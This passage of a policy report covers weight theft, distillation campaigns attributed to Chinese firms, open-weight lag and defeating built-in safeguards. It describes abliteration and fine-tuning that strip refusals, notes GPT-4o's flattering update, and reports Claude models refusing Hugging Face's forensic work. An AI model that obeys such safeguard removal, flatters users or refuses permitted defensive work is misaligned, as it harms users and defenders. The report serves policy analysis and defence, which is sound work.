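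Signatures are mainly useful against tampering. The intruders who got into Cursor's systems through data exposed at Fireworks put an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the server from which Cursor's users download add-ons. It stayed there for about 11 hours. Signing is meant to expose such files, which pose as a trusted publisher's work.

A signature does much less against theft, because a thief can leave it out and plenty of legitimate models don't have one. A registry of stolen models could list their hashes, and a hosting company could refuse any file on the list. This would have caught an exact copy of the Miqu upload. But the users who converted Miqu into a 16-bit format changed its hashes, as would anyone who rounds the weights or trains the model for a few minutes. To catch altered copies, a registry would need to be able to run the watermark and descent tests. Developers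 may hesitate to share what those tests require, because a thief who saw it would know what to remove.

But registries could help with evidence. A developer that claims to have found its mark in a suspect model has to show that it did not invent the secret pattern afterwards to fit the weights. It could put a hash of the pattern in a public log on the day it hands out the copy, and reveal the pattern only in a dispute.

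### What a traced copy is good for

Tracing works best when a company has given copies to a few known recipients. A separate mark in each copy can identify the customer responsible, though not the employee, and rule out the others. Meta would have gained more from this than Mistral, since Meta could not have questioned thousands of researchers. For a break-in like the one at Fireworks, a mark recording the server and date could show whether a copy came from the company that ran the model or the customer that owned it. This would help the victims find and close the security hole, but would not identify the intruder.

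A descent test can establish that one model comes from another, but many people may have held the parent, and someone who downloaded a leaked copy may not have stolen it. To prove a case, investigators must also use ordinary evidence, such as access logs, to show who took the file. Presser's objection about copyright matters less in a case against the leaker, because the developer can rely on a confidentiality agreement or on trade secret law, where the origin of the file is often the hardest thing to prove.

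Whether marks deter anyone depends on what the holder has to lose. An employee or a customer under contract can lose a job or a lawsuit, but foreign intelligence services and anonymous criminals have little reason to care if a developer recognises its model in their hands. The evidence that marks deter even customers is thin. A customer's employee leaked a marked copy of Miqu, though the employee may not have known about the mark.

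Tracing a dangerous model may be most useful for helping hosting companies recognise copies and refuse to store or run them. Meta's requests concerned pages that openly offered LLaMA. To recognise a disguised copy under another name, a company would need one of the tests. Large platforms have reason to cooperate and can act within hours of a reliable match. But they would have to inspect files that customers consider private, and a customer who expects a check can use a smaller company or buy their own chips.

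All of these tests need either a file or answers from a running model. Someone who runs the weights privately on their own machines provides neither, so the model's owner may never learn that the copy exists. If the owner does learn of it, even a perfect match doesn't remove the file, and the police must still find the machine.

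## Copying abilities without taking the weights

Even if a company guards its weights perfectly, competitors can reach the same abilities by training a model on the original's answers, or by learning the methods behind it and building an equivalent. Neither route copies the original weights, so there is no copy to trace or take down. Weight controls therefore keep an ability from others only for as long as competitors need to catch up.

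### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The copier collects prompts that call for the ability it wants, such as programming problems. It sends them to the teacher through ordinary accounts and stores the answers, including the reasoning if the teacher shows any. It then checks the answers, for example by running the code, and discards the bad ones. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, then repeats the process for the kinds of problems the student still gets wrong.

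Copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, known as distillation, takes little data. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 16 gigabytes, less than 2 per cent of a one-terabyte weights file. Generating the tokens would cost under $20,000 at RAND's 2024 estimate of inference costs. A cap on outgoing data doesn't prevent this, because the copier receives only the answers it asked for. Re-running the model to check the answers wouldn't reveal the copying either, because every answer is genuine.

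Epoch AI compared R1 with four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models that had been trained on R1's answers. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of advanced science on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Active parameters are those a model uses for any one token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
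| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but did little better than guessing on GPQA. The students' main training runs used several times less compute than ordinarily trained models need to reach the same GPQA scores, and at least hundreds of times less for MATH. Epoch AI thinks the saving across a broad range of abilities is probably several-fold, though it calls the evidence patchy.

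Distilled models may do well on the tests their makers had in mind but worse elsewhere, especially at recalling facts. To reason well in many settings, a model usually also needs reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own trial and error. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a gap of that size several times smaller but does not close it.

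A student model learns a dangerous ability most easily if the teacher model gives the relevant answers. A host that blocks requests for help with pathogens also keeps those answers out of the student's training data, unless the person copying the model gets past the safeguards. General skill at biology or programming still carries over, and the student lacks the filters around the hosted model.

### The accusations against six Chinese companies

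The US government says that Chinese companies do this on an industrial scale. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) wrote that six companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. (CISA is the US civilian cybersecurity agency.)

| Company | Period | What the agencies allege |
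|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Copied reasoning and specialised skills from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Copied programming and mathematics, using GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Fable 5 for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Copied programming and customer-service skills from Claude models and GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Copied reasoning and programming from Claude and Gemini models for its M2 |
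| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Copied programming and independent work on long tasks from Claude and GPT models for Step 4 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | Collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 |

The agencies say the companies reach American models directly, through foreign cloud providers, and through resellers whose systems hide the customer's identity. A grey market of relay services, known as "transfer stations", helps them get around the ban on users in China. The companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. When a provider blocks one route, their software switches to another. The companies also test the answers for signs that the provider has tampered with them.

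Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times the number needed to distil R1. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" (ASIS International, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign' to Distill AI*). That spring, TechRadar reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington had denied the accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property.

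Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Anthropic released Claude 3.7 about a month after R1 came out, and the other two appeared in August and September 2025, so only later versions of R1 and V3 could have been trained on their answers. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. The claim about Fable 5 is possible, but the public had access to that model for less than three weeks before Kimi K3 came out.

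The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement. Epoch AI's figures suggest a smaller role. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be odd if they got most of their models' abilities by copying. Kratsios conceded that the copies don't match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

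The agencies advise American companies to watch for new accounts that immediately run at their usage limit and for subscriptions with implausibly heavy use. They also recommend sharing information with cloud providers and resellers, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers so that a model trained on them learns less. But a copier can look much like a heavy customer, and a company that guesses wrong gives an honest customer worse answers.

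### Methods that leak

Competitors who know how a model was built can train an equivalent without using its outputs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published in July 2026 as a companion to its study of weight security, lists 44 ways to obtain the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. RAND's earlier list for weights had 38. The researchers consulted 20 experts in AI and security, who rated routes through people, such as careless talk and weak vetting of staff, as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

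Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but a method for building a model is spread across code, documents, messages, slides and the memories of the many employees who need it for their work. Limiting outgoing data doesn't protect a method that can be described briefly. The idea behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Outsiders can also guess some methods by using the product. Epoch AI notes that several other developers produced their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, its first model built to reason at length.

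Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend protecting methods above all by dividing up the knowledge, so that few people know a whole method. Against the strongest states, a company would need isolated rooms, strict vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. They expect these rules to hamper research more than guarding the weights does.

Someone who steals only a method has no finished model to run, but can apply the method to every model they train afterward if they have the chips, data and engineers. Limits on training compute slow this route, but their effect fades as methods improve. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

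Even a competitor that knows the method faces a delay, because it still has to run experiments and then train a model. Epoch AI estimates that the training alone takes perhaps three months. A small academic team took about seven months to come close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, describes a cycle in which one company makes an advance, then others work out what it did and catch up.

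A model can improve without a new main training run. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced its successor, GLM-5.3, in August. The company said that both used the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", the shorter training that follows the main run (noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026)). By October, GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

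An ability is within anyone's reach once an open-weight model has it, so the lag between open-weight and closed models is a rough measure of how long guarding a file can keep an ability from the public. Epoch AI calculates the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number:

lag on day *d* = *d* − *t*

Here *t* is the latest date on which the best model then available was not clearly better than the best open-weight model on day *d*. "Not clearly better" means that the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of repeated calculations with resampled test results. The lag averaged four months from January 1 to May 28, 2026, up from three months for 2023 to October 2025.

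The 5 per cent rule favours the open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, but the two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap widely. If Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as level only when its score was higher, the average lag would be six months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of the tasks a model can finish, and estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the newest figure, which is shorter. It counts the days since the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high as the open-weight model on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days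 behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day between releases, so any single figure depends on when it was measured.

Open-weight models are further behind in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report scores of 160 for the open-weight GLM-5.3, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, and 171 for the best closed models in October. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

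Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, in 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier, though the network had no active defenders.

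| Ability measured | Source | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | Mozilla | About 4.4 months |
| General, December 3, 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| Hacking, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But AISI warned that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since made some of the largest jumps it had seen, and that open-weight models might not match them as quickly. In October, six months after those two models appeared, GLM-5.3 still scored below both on Epoch AI's index.

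Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag is probably longer than these figures. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, and the index can't include models that nobody outside has tested. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight equivalent appears in August, the measured lag is four months, but the company had to guard the weights for seven. Withholding the model also delays distillation, because a copier needs access to the model to collect its answers.

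All these figures are backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes between how long ago the leaders were at the followers' current level and how long the followers will take to reach today's best. The owner of a dangerous model needs the second number, which is a forecast. The two numbers are equal only if progress continues at a steady pace.

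### What a few months are worth

When competitors are this close, weight controls delay the spread of a model's abilities, and they need to hold only until an open-weight model of similar ability is released. A thief who takes the file on release day gets those abilities some months before everyone else can download them. A slow theft gains much less, because an open-weight model of similar general ability might well be available by the time it finishes. In the earlier example of a compressed trillion-parameter model, smuggling out the file took 144 days.

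AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws. Defenders have good reason to hurry. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

Defenders seem to be using the time. So many critical software flaws were reported in October 2026 that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert guesses that more people and money are now going into repairs. He takes reports of overstretched response teams as a sign that the system is working, though he expects the surge of new flaws to last a long time.

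Governments have a worse record. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Infighting in Washington was slowing preparations, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The order against Anthropic that month also cut off vetted defenders' access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, a noticeable part of a four-to-seven-month lead.

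### A longer lead or a rarer ability

The case for weight controls is much stronger when a developer is far ahead, because a thief could then skip a year or more of work. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also suggests the gap could widen, because American companies are building far larger data centres and the leaders can use their best models to speed up their own research.

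Leaders can also overestimate their lead. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But those benchmarks mostly didn't show how well the model could hack, and the October figure of six to seven months is still within Amodei's range.

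An average lag also poorly predicts how long competitors would need to match an ability that only one model has. If a developer had trained a model on private laboratory data and it could design pathogens, competitors without that data might need years to match it, even if their models were nearly as good at programming. For similar reasons, AISI does not extend its hacking results to other abilities. Guarding the weights of a model with a unique ability like this could be very valuable.

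Securing a model's weights would help much less if the developer then sold access to the same dangerous ability. Epoch AI expects distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, to save the most compute when the copier wants one narrow skill, so a rare ability sold to the public could be among the easiest to copy. The developer could block the dangerous answers, or limit the model to a short list of vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. A short list makes distillation harder but leaves every defender who isn't on it waiting for a weaker model.

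## Kimi K3 and what governments can do after a public release

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, to users on its own servers and promised to publish the weights by July 27. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot described it as the largest open-weight model so far but acknowledged that it trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot released the weights on July 27. It posted them on Hugging Face with a technical report and some of the software it uses to run AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). At the 4 bits per parameter Moonshot chose, the file takes up about 1.4 terabytes.

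For eleven days, only Moonshot held K3, just as only Anthropic held Fable 5 in June. The US government could stop Anthropic with a letter but had no such power over a company in Beijing. After July 27, even Moonshot could no longer withdraw the model.

### How capable K3 was

*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that a week after its announcement, K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index and second on that of another testing firm, Vals AI.

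K3 was weaker at hacking, the ability that worried officials most. AISI and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined K3 while it was still a hosted model and published their results on July 23. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests, one of which is ExploitBench. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking until then. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

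The second test was UK AISI's simulated 32-step attack on an undefended company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gave it a way in, though the test network was deliberately built with a path for the attacker.

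The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the versions on sale have them on. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from writing exploits or attacking the network. The gap between K3 and the American models was therefore smaller for a criminal than the scores suggest.

### What officials in Washington considered

The Trump administration had looked at restricting Chinese models before K3. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, Commerce considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List in 2025, which would have required American firms to get a licence to export to them. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning, and the White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and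 accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation blocked all of these plans.

K3 revived proposals to restrict Chinese AI companies and their models. About a week after the announcement, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". Moonshot denied the charge. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, senior officials also discussed barring US cloud companies from doing business with the makers of Chinese open-weight models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) adds three other options: a ban on Chinese models in government systems, disclosure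 rules, and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators.

| Measure | Where it acts | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on Moonshot | Commerce | Americans could no longer pay Moonshot or sign contracts with it |
| Entity List | Commerce, and compute for later models | American firms would need a licence to send Moonshot chips or other goods |
| Barring US cloud companies from business with the makers | Commerce and compute | Moonshot would lose any American chips it rents and its large American hosts |
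| Liability for hosts | Hosting | Hosts would guard K3 more closely or drop it |
| Commerce rule against hosting Chinese models | Hosting | American hosts would have to drop K3 |
| Procurement rules | Commerce | Federal agencies, and perhaps their contractors, would stop using K3 |
| Warnings and disclosure rules | Commerce | Cautious companies would avoid K3 |

None of these measures affects the weights. American export law could not have kept them from foreigners either, because it exempts published software.

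Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would have affected K3's users less than the debate suggests. A source told Axios that a listing would effectively cut off American access to a company's models, but Commerce had already listed Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Its models still run inside the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf, and Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack. People can download a published model without sending anything to the company that made it. A listing can make the company's next model harder to train if it also closes the routes around export controls. Kratsios said that Moonshot had used advanced American chips directly and through data centres in Thailand.

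Sanctions on Moonshot might have done more, because of K3's licence. Any company that runs models as a service and has annual revenue above $20 million must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. If Moonshot were sanctioned, American companies could not sign one. The licence would then keep K3 off the large American platforms, unless a host ignored it and Moonshot could not enforce it.

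### What a ban cannot undo

A company that finds a fault in a hosted model can go back to the previous version. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Even Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official who wants tough action against Chinese developers, accepts that no ban can recall weights already on someone's server.

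The essay proposes using a Commerce programme that reviews foreign information and communications technology for security risks. Commerce could use it to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to them. Two earlier bans are precedents. In June 2024 Commerce banned the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law can force the company to cooperate with the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a whole category of connected-car technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

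The Kaspersky precedent fits Moonshot's hosted service better than the published weights. Antivirus software has deep access to users' machines and needs constant updates from its maker, so a ban on the supplier soon makes installed copies much less useful. K3 needs no updates, and a copy on an American server sends no data to China. The essay describes other dangers, such as hidden instructions in a web page or document that take over a model acting on a user's behalf. These dangers are reasons to test any model, including an American one, before relying on it.

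### What a rule on hosts can reach

A rule on hosts would affect more users than any other measure officials discussed. A few American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together to run K3, so most people will use it in someone else's data centre. The rule would quickly affect banks, hospitals and software firms that buy AI through large cloud platforms, since these companies have lawyers, contracts and a lot to lose. Procurement rules and warnings affect the same kind of customer.

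The rule would have much less effect on people who run K3 themselves. A company with its own chips has no outside host to regulate. Someone can also rent bare machines from a cloud company and load K3 onto them, and the cloud company may not know which model is running. To enforce a ban there, the cloud company would have to inspect its customers' files and, if a user had retrained and renamed K3, test whether the model descends from K3.

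The rule would not apply to hosts in other countries. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary, argues that an American ban would handicap American researchers and do little about hacking, since everyone else could still get the model. This is convincing for cross-border crime, but less so for harm to the company that uses the model, such as insecure code written by K3, because a domestic rule can reduce that harm.

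Too strict a rule could also push users towards less careful hosts. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, expected the government to create just enough legal uncertainty to make regulated companies avoid Chinese models. He warned that scaring off the largest cloud companies would "just drive startups to sketchier providers", according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. A large host can screen requests to K3 and close abusers' accounts, as Anthropic does for its own models. Requiring hosts to do this may prevent more misuse than a rule that drives K3 off their servers.

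Companies that host these models have had little reason to test them for safety. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* finds that Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly, including the Chinese ones, and it leaves safety testing to customers. The liability rule that the White House dropped in 2025 would have shifted that responsibility to hosts.

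### From a threatened ban to milder measures

The threat of a ban faded over the summer. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against one, and the administration turned to making American models more competitive. On August 4 the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing new models before release. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, says the framework leaves out American open-weight models. Only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities are to go through the voluntary tests, though open-weight ones might have to later if they improve sharply.

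The exemption probably reflects how far behind American open-weight models are and the administration's wish to help them catch up. But testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because the developer of a hosted model can still fix or withdraw it after release.

*US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that in late August the White House was still considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. By mid-October it had not put any of the models' makers on the Entity List over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mixture of procurement bans, support for American open-weight models, and technical defences that companies such as Anthropic use against distillation.

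China's government could have restricted the weights themselves. In July, Uren cited reports that it was considering export restrictions on the country's open-weight models, and he doubted that it would long accept the free circulation of powerful models with easily removed safeguards. No restriction stopped Moonshot's next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company introduced on October 24. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed in early November that the weights were on Hugging Face.

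Chinese companies have commercial reasons to keep publishing model weights. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, a company that lacks the chips to serve every user can still gain influence if others run its model. American chip controls have added to that shortage, making open release more attractive to the companies the controls were meant to slow down.

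### The case for open release

Hugging Face's investigation of the OpenAI attack in July is the best recent argument for open-weight models. Its staff had to show an AI model real attack commands and malicious code to find out what the intruders had done. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that they first tried Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish studying an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and had AI agents go through the full record of the attack. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days, and the sensitive data never left the company.

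Anthropic could reduce such refusals by giving more defenders a version with fewer safeguards, as it did for the partners who use Mythos 5. But a defender would still need the company's permission, which the June order overrode, whereas nobody could have switched off Hugging Face's copy of GLM-5.2.

Brookings gives other reasons to want open weights. Outsiders can examine the models directly. Drones and cars can run smaller ones without waiting for a distant server or stopping when a cloud company has an outage. Open weights also let people build their own software around a model, and they keep a handful of closed providers from dominating the market. Brookings compares a ban with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices, less choice and less innovation in the United States.

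Microsoft and other companies make a similar case in their public letter, asking for continued access to open models that are already available worldwide, "with proportionate safeguards". The letter does not mention China. According to *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, 179 companies have signed it, including Google, SpaceX and Amazon, which joined later.

Most participants in this debate have money at stake. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and that firms such as Replit, which makes coding tools, gain from cheaper models. On the other side, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had urged the administration to restrict their Chinese rivals on national security grounds, although OpenAI later signed the letter.

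Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he opposed a ban on open-weight models, calling it protectionist and ineffective. He wanted stricter limits on chip exports to China, measures against distillation by Chinese companies, and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Those tests would also have covered the models that the White House exempted a week later.

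Amodei also rejected the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. "It seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true," he wrote. The Hugging Face case shows that refusals can delay defenders in an emergency, but an attacker who downloads GLM-5.2 avoids refusals too, so the case doesn't settle who gains more. That depends largely on how fast people repair their systems, and a small company or a hospital with no security team may take far longer than Hugging Face did.

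Just Security's essay on regulation supports letting any model onto the American market if it passes tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. China already requires developers, including foreign ones, to pass a government review of their models' content before offering them to the public. An American testing requirement would have much the same reach as a rule on hosts, since people could still download a model that failed and run it privately. The essay objects to using national security powers to settle complaints about distillation, and suggests taking them to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American intellectual property.

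### Safeguards inside published weights

Once the file is public, the only safeguards that remain are those its developer has built into the weights. Most developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights. Users can undo this training by fine-tuning or by "abliteration", which finds and removes the part of the model's internal activity that produces refusals. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight models that people have altered specifically to disable their safeguards. Users who don't know how to do this can download one of them.

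A developer can instead keep the dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), led by Kyle O'Brien, one of Casper's co-authors. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with material relevant to biological weapons removed. According to *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, the models scored close to guessing on questions about such material and kept their general abilities. Someone could try to restore the knowledge with further training, but after 300 million tokens of relevant documents, the filtered models still did much worse than an unfiltered one. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

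The filtered models could still use dangerous information from a user's prompt or a search tool. The researchers added circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce a harmful answer. This helped, but none of their defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and gave it documents containing the dangerous information. The filter also removed many harmless texts.

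K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more thorough filtering. They also cite a study by Wallace and colleagues that found filtering ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best when a developer removes a whole field of science, and to work less well for narrow topics or for attitudes such as a willingness to refuse.

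Hacking may be the hardest case, because a model learns to attack software from much the same material that teaches it to write and repair software. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot tried to limit this ability in K3.1 Pro and announced the reduction together with the model. If a developer only trains a model not to use an ability, users can probably restore it. If the model never had the ability, users would have to teach it themselves, but defenders would have to do without it too.

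Casper and colleagues expect that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make that harder. They want developers to test, before publishing a model, what it can do after someone has deliberately tampered with it, since users will have that version too. They also suggest releasing a model in stages, starting on the developer's own servers, where staff can watch for unexpected uses and still change their plans.

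Moonshot followed that order, releasing the weights for both K3 and K3.1 Pro eleven days after announcing each model. UK AISI and CAISI had time to run a few tests on K3 and publish the results four days before the weights came out. They had little time for anything else, and the release date did not depend on their findings.

One developer's restraint also has little effect if another has published a stronger model. When Moonshot announced in October that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, anyone could already download GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking.

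## How much compute a copied model needs

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but running it takes chips, and some uses take far more than others. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025; revised version, GovAI, October 2025), Oxford University philosopher Toby Ord argued that if models get more of their ability from heavy computation at the time of use, a copy of the weights is less useful to someone without many chips. Guarding the weights and releasing them openly would then both matter less.

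### Ord's argument

For years developers improved their models mainly by pre-training larger ones, which means using more compute to teach them to predict more text. By late 2024, people inside the leading companies were reporting only modest gains from models much larger than GPT-4. OpenAI had also published a chart for o1 on which the model's mathematics scores rose with the compute it spent on each question. Ord suggested a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute:

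effective growth = growth in pre-training compute + 0.7 × growth in inference compute

A model that uses 10,000 times as much compute on a question performs as if its developer had used about 600 times as much compute for pre-training. Ord warned that the methods for using extra inference compute often plateau, after which more compute adds little.

He then imagined that training compute stays near GPT-4's level while the compute used for each task grows a hundredfold. The developer's chips could then run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. A thief would avoid the cost of training, which falls about fourfold a year for a model of a given capability, but would still have to pay for every answer. At the scale of a leading commercial service, running the model would cost far more than training it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model would have the same running costs.

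Ord is more cautious in the October version. He puts the plateau at roughly GPT-5's level and writes that the value of guarding weights falls only "somewhat". He also adds an exception for thieves who want very good answers to a few questions, such as how to get a chemical or biological weapon. They can use a lot of compute on each question, so more models, including weaker ones, could become good enough to help them.

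Ord also expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls on chips to become less effective, so his argument doesn't lead directly to compute controls. Pre-training works best with a huge number of chips in one place, but a company can spread inference over many sites.

### Compute spent on users and compute spent in training

The argument holds only if developers spend the extra inference compute on users' requests. They can also spend it during training, by letting a model reason at length about many problems and then training a new model to give the same answers without the long reasoning. Anyone who steals the new model's weights then gets that ability too.

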